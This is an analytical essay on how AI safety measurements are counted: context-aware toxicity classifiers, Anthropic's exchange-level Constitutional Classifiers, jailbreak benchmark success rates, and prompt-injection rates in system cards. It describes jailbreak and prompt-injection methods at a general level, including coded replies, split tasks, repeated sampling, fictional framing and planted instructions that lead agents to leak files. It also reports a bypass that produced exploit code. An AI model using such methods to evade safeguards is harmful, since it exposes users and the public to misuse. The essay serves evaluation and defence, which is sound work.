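Giving context to a classifier doesn't reliably help. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no improvement on Wikipedia, probably because too few comments depended on context to affect the average score, while Yu and colleagues found a significant improvement on Reddit. Large language models can also wrongly flag comments that use the word "you" often. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without "you" or a related form, but 51% of those with four or more. Single human raters flagged 6% and 10%. This problem matters more now that Perspective API is due to close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

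Haiku's toxicity ratings rose deeper in a thread because later replies address people more often, while human labels showed a slight fall. Giving Haiku the previous comment made the false rise larger. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, but it shows that a model may not use context as a person would.

### The case for single messages, and its limits

Message classifiers are cheap, and they are fast enough to block a prompt before the chatbot answers. In a 2025 guide to moderating posts with its Claude models, Anthropic estimated that checking a billion short posts a month with a small model would cost $2,590. Correcting a decimal-point error in the calculation raises that to about $9,000, not counting the instructions sent with the posts. Judging each message together with all the earlier ones can cost far more. In a conversation of 100 equally long messages, the classifier would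 have to process 5,050 messages' worth of text instead of 100, unless it could reuse earlier computation.

A service that judges one message at a time can also discard each message afterwards, which protects privacy. It can explain a decision by pointing to the text and the rule it broke, so the user knows what to contest. Message-level analysis works best when the text itself does the harm, as with a threat, a slur aimed at someone or the publication of a private address. Blocking that text prevents much of the harm, whoever wrote it and whatever they planned to do next.

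A message classifier works less well when the harm depends on facts outside the text. Meta acknowledges that judging defamation or election misinformation may require up-to-date knowledge. A single message also seldom shows who is asking or why. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a certain office closes on Monday, which gyms are nearby on Wednesday, and how to find someone's new address on Friday. The first two requests are ordinary, and the third could come from an old friend. Together they may suggest that he is stalking a former partner. A classifier that checks each message separately can also miss a harmful task that someone has deliberately split into innocent-looking requests.

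As a partial remedy, Anthropic's guide suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and having a person review users who send many medium-risk ones. This requires the service to keep some record of each user, which gives up part of the privacy advantage. It would catch someone who repeatedly comes close to breaking the rules, but probably not the stalker, because two of his three messages would add nothing to his record.

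## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: judging a reply together with its prompt

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude models to stop them from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, published in 2025, one classifier judged the user's prompt and another judged the reply. In January 2026 the company published a design in which a classifier judges each reply together with its prompt, which changed the unit of analysis from the message to the exchange.

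### Why the reply needs its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of these classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of rules that, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write example prompts and replies, and the researchers trained the classifiers on these examples. The reply classifier read only Claude's reply and could stop it partway through.

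Some replies can be recognised as harmful only when read with their prompt. If a user and a chatbot have agreed on a code, the reply may look like ordinary advice about something else. Sharma and colleagues had trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but it had to classify the prompt before there was a reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, still got disguised requests past the prompt classifier and disguised answers past the reply classifier.

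The new exchange classifier judges the prompt, then judges the reply as Claude writes it, using the prompt and the earlier conversation as context. A disguised request often becomes recognisable once Claude begins to answer it. Llama Guard already used the prompt as context for judging replies, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea against people paid to break it. An exchange classifier still can't detect a task that someone has split across separate sessions.

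### A cheap check before an expensive one

Using the larger classifier on every reply made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

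In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flags still go through.

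The probe must give a score after every token, but its training examples have only one label per exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Standard training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to score it at 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't stop a reply. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe found most suspicious. If z_t is the averaged score at token t, the weight of that token is

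w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_s) over all tokens s)

The training error for the exchange is the weighted sum of the errors at its tokens. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening has low scores and so little weight, and the probe incurs little penalty for scoring it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm ends the reply, which is the any-message rule applied to tokens.

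### What counts as a successful attack

The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get Claude to answer eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. In the later tests, it had to work on all eight.

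This demanding criterion comes from a risk model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone with only basic scientific training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person also couldn't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the strategy would have to work reliably.

The repeated-attempts formula applies when one success is enough, but some projects need every one of N answers. If each attempt to get an answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting all N is p^N. For ten answers, that is about 0.6% when p is 60% and about 60% when p is 95%. These figures are not forecasts, since real attackers can retry and some steps are harder than others, but they show why a strategy that works nearly every time is much more dangerous than one that works slightly more often than not.

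### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems:

| Classifiers | Guarded model | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Strategies answering all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
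| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design, but it had only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally hard to break per query, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The three exchange-based systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The same calculation for that total gives a probability a little under 5%, which is better evidence of an improvement.

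The change of unit is harder to credit for the improvement, because other things changed too. The systems guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The classifier that read the replies was also larger in the exchange system than in the older one. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

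The denominator is also flawed because it includes only queries from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter is meant to exclude people who used their free access for something else, but it also excludes attackers who were rarely refused. The zero for the two-stage system covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

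The times to discovery rest on even fewer cases. By the red-teamers' estimates, the four strategies that answered all eight questions against the older system took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such strategy against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that no other system had a minimum discovery time that long. However, the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally secure.

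### Refusals on real traffic

A classifier that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so the robustness results mean little without refusal rates. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming for the first paper would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The often-quoted refusal figure of 0.38% is for a later version, which Sharma and colleagues tested mainly with automated attacks.

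The 0.38% and 0.05% figures, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop, measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the first paper, says this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the production system would have refused during a month when it ran in the background. If each conversation had eight exchanges and refusals were independent, refusing 0.05% of exchanges would affect 0.4% of conversations, and the drop would disappear.

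The rules differed as well. The 0.38% version covered only chemical weapons, and a version with the prototype's broader rules refused about 1.74% of traffic. The fairest comparison is probably the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who rebuilt the older design and measured a refusal rate of 0.073%, against 0.038% for the single-exchange classifier, 0.036% for the two-stage system and 0.050% for the production system. The production system therefore refuses about a third less than the older design, but more than the two-stage system it replaced. These averages understate the effect on some users. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for questions about chemistry, so a chemist would notice the classifiers more than most users.

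A higher error rate can be acceptable when a flag doesn't block anything. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude briefly assesses the whole conversation after each reply and scores its priority for human review. The system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false positive rate of 1%. Refusing 1% of harmless exchanges would annoy far more people than sending the same share for possible review.

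### Queries, strategies and hours

The red-teaming results look different when the unit is a single query. Sharma and colleagues tried a random sample of prompts from their bounty programme on several versions of Claude. About 14% got a harmful answer from a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5%, or one in 200, did when both classifiers were added. The 2026 tests of the older design found one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries. The two rates differ mostly because the 2026 tests counted strategies that got answers to at least six questions, rather than single harmful answers. Anthropic's announcement says the exchange classifier cut "successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half", but that drop was in the number of high-risk strategies per query. The share of attempts that succeeded could have changed by more or less than that.

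A rate per query also depends on how attackers work. An attacker who sends thousands of careless prompts lowers the rate, even though the system is no safer.

Counting strategies avoids this problem and accounts for reuse. One person may spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak, but once it is public, others can copy it in minutes. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic therefore also considered on how many days public jailbreaks would be available. It expected highly effective ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it would usually find and fix them quickly.

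A single jailbreak strategy is too narrow a unit of analysis if attackers can combine several. None of the 113 reports in Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme contained answers to all ten questions, but four contained answers to even the most resistant question, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. A group that pooled its reports would have had an answer to every question without a universal jailbreak.

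A public demo in February 2025 had a similar result. Four participants, counting a team of two as one, got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic classed only the team's strategy as universal and one other as borderline. Someone building a weapon would care about the eight answers, however many strategies it took to get them. The four were 1.2% of the 339 participants who passed at least one question, or 0.03% of the 13,960 people who tried the demo.

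Hours of effort measure how hard an attack is. According to the safeguards report, the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic used a similar figure to judge its rewards. A maximum bounty of $26,000 for 50 hours comes to $520 an hour, which gives a skilled finder some reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it. But the 50-hour average excludes everyone who failed. Together, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly 925 hours per complete success.

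Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 580 hours. A team of four working full time would reach 580 hours in under four weeks. Real attackers would probably need longer, because they would lack the automatic grader that told participants which answers were good enough, but automated tools can replace many hours of human work.

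Strategies and hours are suitable measures for rare catastrophic misuse because most people who attack a chatbot will never try to build a weapon, yet their failed prompts largely determine any rate per query. The danger comes from the few who would persist, and depends on how much work they must do and whether one discovery would work throughout the project. If a single answer were enough to cause great harm, the share of questions answered would matter more. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

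### One bypass or a universal one

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on the less restricted Mythos 5. The government acted because it had learned of a single bypass, in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

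Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and distinguishes it from a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to all attacks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

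Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale rates each technique by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Breadth counts partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But the draft allows a higher rating for a narrow technique if one of its outputs is severe enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. In that case, a single exchange could cause most of the harm.

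## Jailbreak benchmarks: attempts and goals

Anthropic's red-teamers looked for one strategy that would work on many questions. Academic jailbreak studies more often use a benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests. Researchers send each request to a model, usually after using an attack to alter or disguise it, and a judge decides whether the model complied. Each request is a goal, and the main result is the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, and that researchers may make hundreds of attempts at each goal.

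### One name for two rates

In a one-shot test of n goals, the model gives one response per goal. Let s_i be 1 if the judge counts the response to goal i as a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

one-shot rate = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

If the attacker gets k attempts at each goal, let m_i be 1 if at least one of the k responses to goal i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Then

success within k attempts = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n) / n

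Both formulas divide by the number of goals, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many attempts were made. Suppose a researcher makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The success rate within ten attempts is 5% if every attempt at the same five goals succeeds, but 50% if one attempt succeeds at each of fifty goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues found two papers that used "Top-1" for different measures: the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and the success rate of the single best attack. For the same attacks and goals, the first measure is always at least as high as the second, because it lets the attacker use a different attack for each goal. It is also hard to define one attempt when an attack takes a whole conversation or hijacks an agent.

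### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate much like a survival rate in a clinical trial. It estimates the probability that an attacker with certain goals and resources would succeed, under some definition of success. They set two conditions for comparing such rates.

Comparing attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and a larger sample can't make up for a lack of either. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical comparison would fail this condition if it set the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment against the share alive three years after the old one. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately estimate its own probability, which depends on the choice of goals and on the judge.

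Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, while a rival called GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation samples many responses to the unchanged request under different settings. The researchers took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG searched for an effective addition to the request over 500 steps, but the researchers then took only one response per goal.

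The 89% is therefore close to a rate of success within 392 attempts, while the 31% is a rate of success in one attempt. If every goal had the same chance of success, just under 0.6% per response would be enough to reach 89% in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the versions it produced during its search. That would equalise the number of responses but not the computation, since GCG's search itself needs a lot of computation.

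When they repeated the experiment, the one-shot rate on the 13B model stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, so most of the apparent advantage came from making many attempts with more varied responses.

### Asking the same question again

A complicated attack should at least do better than repeating the plain request. An earlier comparison of 17 attacks on eight models allowed the attacks about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from that comparison and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B, one of the models that had looked safest, sampling 50 responses. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best attack had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%.

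The 83% probably overstates the danger. The researchers used a different judge from the original study, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 2.0, twice the highest value in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Responses at that setting can be incoherent. Many of the goals also weren't very harmful. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

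Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with more plainly harmful goals and a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. They chose 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, the success rate was zero on all three of their automatic judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

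They conclude that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out, and that developers should report how the chance of failure grows with repeated requests instead of relying on one refusal. That seems right even if the 42% is only roughly correct. But repeated requests are less useful to an attacker who can't recognise the good response among 99 bad ones. Measuring success within k attempts assumes that the attacker can judge responses as well as the researcher can. Someone who asks for a program can run it to see whether it works, but a novice who asks for a chemical procedure may have no safe way to check it.

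### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight attacks on three small models, again with 50 goals. On one model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario scored 32%. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches and up to 25 responses per goal, while the fictional scenario had one. When the researchers limited each attack to five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%.

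The number of attempts can't fully explain the reversal. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and a search that starts badly may continue to do badly. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the complete experiment, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between runs.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving 11 attacks the same maximum number of calls to the model under attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model to refine the request, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 goals after five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request. After 100 calls, best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The early ranking is more secure, because TAP led by 34 goals after five calls and best-of-N led by only nine after 100. *Statistical Estimation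 of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that was behind on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

The right number of attempts depends on the risk model. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may care mostly about the first five attempts, while someone who has downloaded a model can make thousands in private. A curve showing the success rate at each number of attempts covers both cases, which a single percentage can't do. He and colleagues count calls to the target model because every such attack needs them and the provider can see them. But this count leaves out other computation. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, an average of 3.9 per goal, also made many calls to a helper model that wrote its prompts.

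### Why average rates don't extrapolate

Calculating the success rate for many attempts from the one-attempt rate requires far less testing than making 1,000 attempts at every goal, but it can overestimate success. The fictional-scenario attack achieved 32% of goals with one response. If every goal had the same 32% chance, five independent responses would achieve 85% of goals, but the measured figure was 66%.

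The most likely reason is that some goals are much easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a success probability of 0 for half the goals and 0.2 for the other half, averaging 0.1. Applying the repeated-attempts formula to that average gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65% of goals achieved within ten attempts. The true figure is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or 45%. After 100 attempts, the formula gives almost 100%, while the true rate is 50%.

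The correct calculation applies the formula to each goal before averaging:

success within k attempts = average over all goals of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

where p_i is the success probability for goal i and attempts are independent. Whenever the probabilities differ and k is above one, putting the average into the formula gives too high a rate. Extra attempts at easy goals add little because those goals have usually succeeded already.

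Estimating each goal's probability separately can lead to the opposite error. If a goal fails 100 times out of 100, its estimated probability is zero, and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. A goal with a true chance of one in 300 will probably fail 100 times in a row, yet it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success within 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, their predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate.

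They did better by modelling how success probabilities are spread across goals. They assumed that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the results of n attempts per goal. If A_n is the measured rate of success within n attempts, the predicted rate for a larger number N is

A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − A_n) × (n/N)^α

The more common very hard goals are, the lower the fitted number α is and the more slowly the success rate rises. For example, if α is 0.4 and 30% of goals have resisted 100 attempts, about 12% should still resist after 1,000. The average error fell to 1.66 points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives a similar explanation for repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, where a long tail of problems with tiny success rates slows progress on the whole set.

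The beta model assumes that every goal can succeed, so its predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack for which this curve fitted poorly. Some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share failed all 100. The model still fitted badly after the researchers allowed for a group of goals with zero chance of success, because one beta curve couldn't describe both the goals that nearly always succeeded and those that rarely did. Even 100 failures don't prove that a goal is impossible, because its success probability could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Whether the curve levels off at 60% or keeps rising towards 100% is therefore partly an assumption.

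### The spread over attack settings

Most attacks have settings of their own, and papers often report only the best or a few. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers publish the success rate for each setting they tried, along with the best rate, the mean, and the share of goals on which at least one setting worked, which they call union coverage. They tested two attacks on Mistral 7B with 100 goals:

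| Attack | Settings | Best | Mean | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model refines the request) | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning (the request is in a code) | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Maple and colleagues argue that the success rates of other settings matter even if a competent attacker would use the best one. Different settings succeed on different goals, they say, so a defender who prepares only for the best one will miss some. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting for the coded attack achieved 17% of goals, but all 36 settings together achieved 43%.

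Union coverage still measures the rate of success within several attempts. Trying 36 settings takes at least 36 attempts per goal, and using the best setting 36 times would probably have produced some of the same gain. The study ran each setting once, so it can't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of varied settings. For PAIR with three rounds of refinement, the three prompt templates scored 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on about 93% of goals, and the actual figure was 88%. This gives little reason to think that the templates are suited to different goals.

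The mean can mislead too, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding a dozen ineffective settings lowers it even though the model is no safer. The best rate tends to be slightly too high because chance partly determines which setting scores highest. Researchers could correct for that by choosing the setting on one set of goals and measuring its success rate on another. Publishing results for every goal and setting would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

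### Judges that disagree

So far the argument has mostly taken the judge's word for what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. One searched for standard refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none. Another was a trained classifier. The third was a language model, Qwen3 30B, which followed written instructions to score how specific and convincing an answer was. These are the rates for four of their attacks, averaged over the three models:

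| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The other rows show that no judge is consistently stricter than the rest, since the classifier scored the fictional scenario at zero and Qwen3 scored it at more than a third. Qwen3 was not independent of the attacks, because it helped to run two of them, and nobody had checked its accuracy on these responses.

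*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. This isn't a general error rate, because the sample was unusually hard. People labelled only responses that a fifth automatic judge had marked as harmful, so that judge had misclassified every harmless response in the sample. But responses flagged as harmful determine the rate of success within k attempts, because a single one counts as a success.

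In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction applies a precision measured per response to a success rate measured per goal. It works if the attack stops at the first flagged response, but the corrected rate can be far too low if the attacker continues. If precision is 20% and the judge's errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses for a goal is truly harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal.

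A judge's errors may also be concentrated in one attack. The study by He and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 as its judge. At the 11% false positive rate from Meta's own test, 100 failed attempts at a goal would almost always produce at least one false success. Yet when one of the 11 attacks failed on all 200 goals against one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge flagged none of the 20,000 responses. It evidently handles uniform refusals well, but it could still make many mistakes on the garbled or evasive responses that other attacks provoke. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want error rates reported separately for each attack and each model.

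### Vulnerabilities and rankings

A benchmark can show that a vulnerability exists. One harmful answer, checked by a competent person, proves that the model can produce one, whether it took one attempt or 1,000. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. The finding that a model may comply with a request it previously refused also holds, although the exact percentage depends on the judge.

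Rankings of attacks or models are much weaker evidence when the numbers come from papers with different attempts, settings or judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Which model appears safer therefore depends on the judge.

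Some rankings are more reliable. Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three of Nguyen and colleagues' judges, so it was probably the easiest of their three models to attack with those methods, though the models did not all run under the same settings. To conclude more than that, researchers would need to use the same goals, compare the models over different numbers of attempts, and check the judge against human judgments of responses from each model.

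Even a careful ranking of models doesn't justify ranking categories of harm by how often models comply. A model may comply with more requests about adult content than about crime because the benchmark's requests about adult content are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if the requests in each category were a fair sample of what people actually ask.

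## Prompt injection results in system cards: attempts and scenarios

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing an ordinary task for a user, such as summarising emails. An agent that follows them may forward private files or send money to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Some developers report how well their models resist prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards from 2026 often give two rates for the same test, one per attempt and one per scenario, and these can differ by a factor of fifty or more.

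### Two rates for the same attacks

A scenario is one simulated job in which an attacker has one harmful aim. The attempt rate is the share of all attempts that hijack the agent, and the scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The table shows results from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July). Each model reasoned at length before acting and ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. "Computer use" means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

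| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Breached scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.29% | 8 of 389 (2.1%) |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (62.8%) |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
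| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The browser test of Opus 4.8 consisted of ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, or 1,290 in total. The 31.5% success rate leaves out attempts in which the model never saw the planted instruction, so at most about 406 attempts succeeded. Those successes fell in 81 environments, where at most about half the attempts worked, and every attempt failed in the other 48. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 126 of the 129 environments.

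Opus 5 has almost the same per-attempt success rate for prompt injections in coding as in computer use, but the roughly 45 coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 computer use successes came from one. The choice of unit also affects how much a new model seems to improve. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the per-attempt success rate in coding fell by a factor of more than twelve, while the number of breached scenarios fell by less than half.

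The attempt rate and the scenario rate sometimes move in opposite directions. Anthropic's safeguards lowered Opus 4.8's attempt rate in computer use from 7.14% to 5.11%, yet the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight. In one scenario, all 200 attempts failed without safeguards, but one of 200 succeeded with them. Anthropic reasonably treats this as noise, since one lucky attempt in a set of 14 scenarios can move the scenario rate by seven percentage points. The two rates can also rank models differently. In the browser test, attackers succeeded on a smaller share of attempts against Opus 4.7 than against Sonnet 4.6 (40.0% versus 50.7%) but breached a slightly larger share of environments (78.3% versus 76.0%).

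Results from different cards are often not comparable. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the earlier browser test, so Anthropic had professional red-teamers develop harder attacks. Its reported browser rate is therefore a hundred times that of Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. The column labels can also mislead. The two older cards label their coding and computer-use columns "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", but Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reprints the same Opus 4.8 figures as shares of attempts and of scenarios, so "1 attempt" seems to mean the average over all 200.

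### What the 0.2% and 2.0% measure

The best-known figures for Opus 5 come from a different test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that people devised against various models. Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of hijacking Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance of doing so at least once in 15 attempts. The figures are 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

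Anthropic describes Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked as Opus 5, which is true for 15 attempts. For one attempt, the ratio is about fifteen. The ratio falls with more attempts because Sol's failures are more concentrated in particular scenarios. If they had been spread evenly across scenarios, Sol's attack success rate within 15 attempts would have been about 38%. The comparison may also make Sol look safer relative to Opus 5 than it is, since Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had some.

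The figures for Opus 5 may reflect very few successful attacks. If Anthropic ran each attack once and weighted them equally, 0.2% of 1,130 would be two or three attacks, and Opus 4.8's 0.5% would be five or six. A difference that small would not be enough on its own to show that Opus 5 is more resistant, though the coding and browser results also suggest it is.

Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, with its own system card, since Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of another recent card, reports that resistance to these attacks has improved again.

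### "0.5%" and "every model failed"

The benchmark grew out of a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants breached every model at least once.

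The 0.5% success rate and the finding that every model failed describe the same data in different units. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so 0.5% is around 60 successes. These covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. When the unit is the whole model, one success counts as a breach, and all 13 models were breached. A much safer model would probably have failed that test too. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of success, 12,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of breaching the model. The finding that every model failed is good evidence that no model in the contest was immune, but it doesn't distinguish Opus 4.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants breached in all 37 scenarios.

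Even the per-attempt success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

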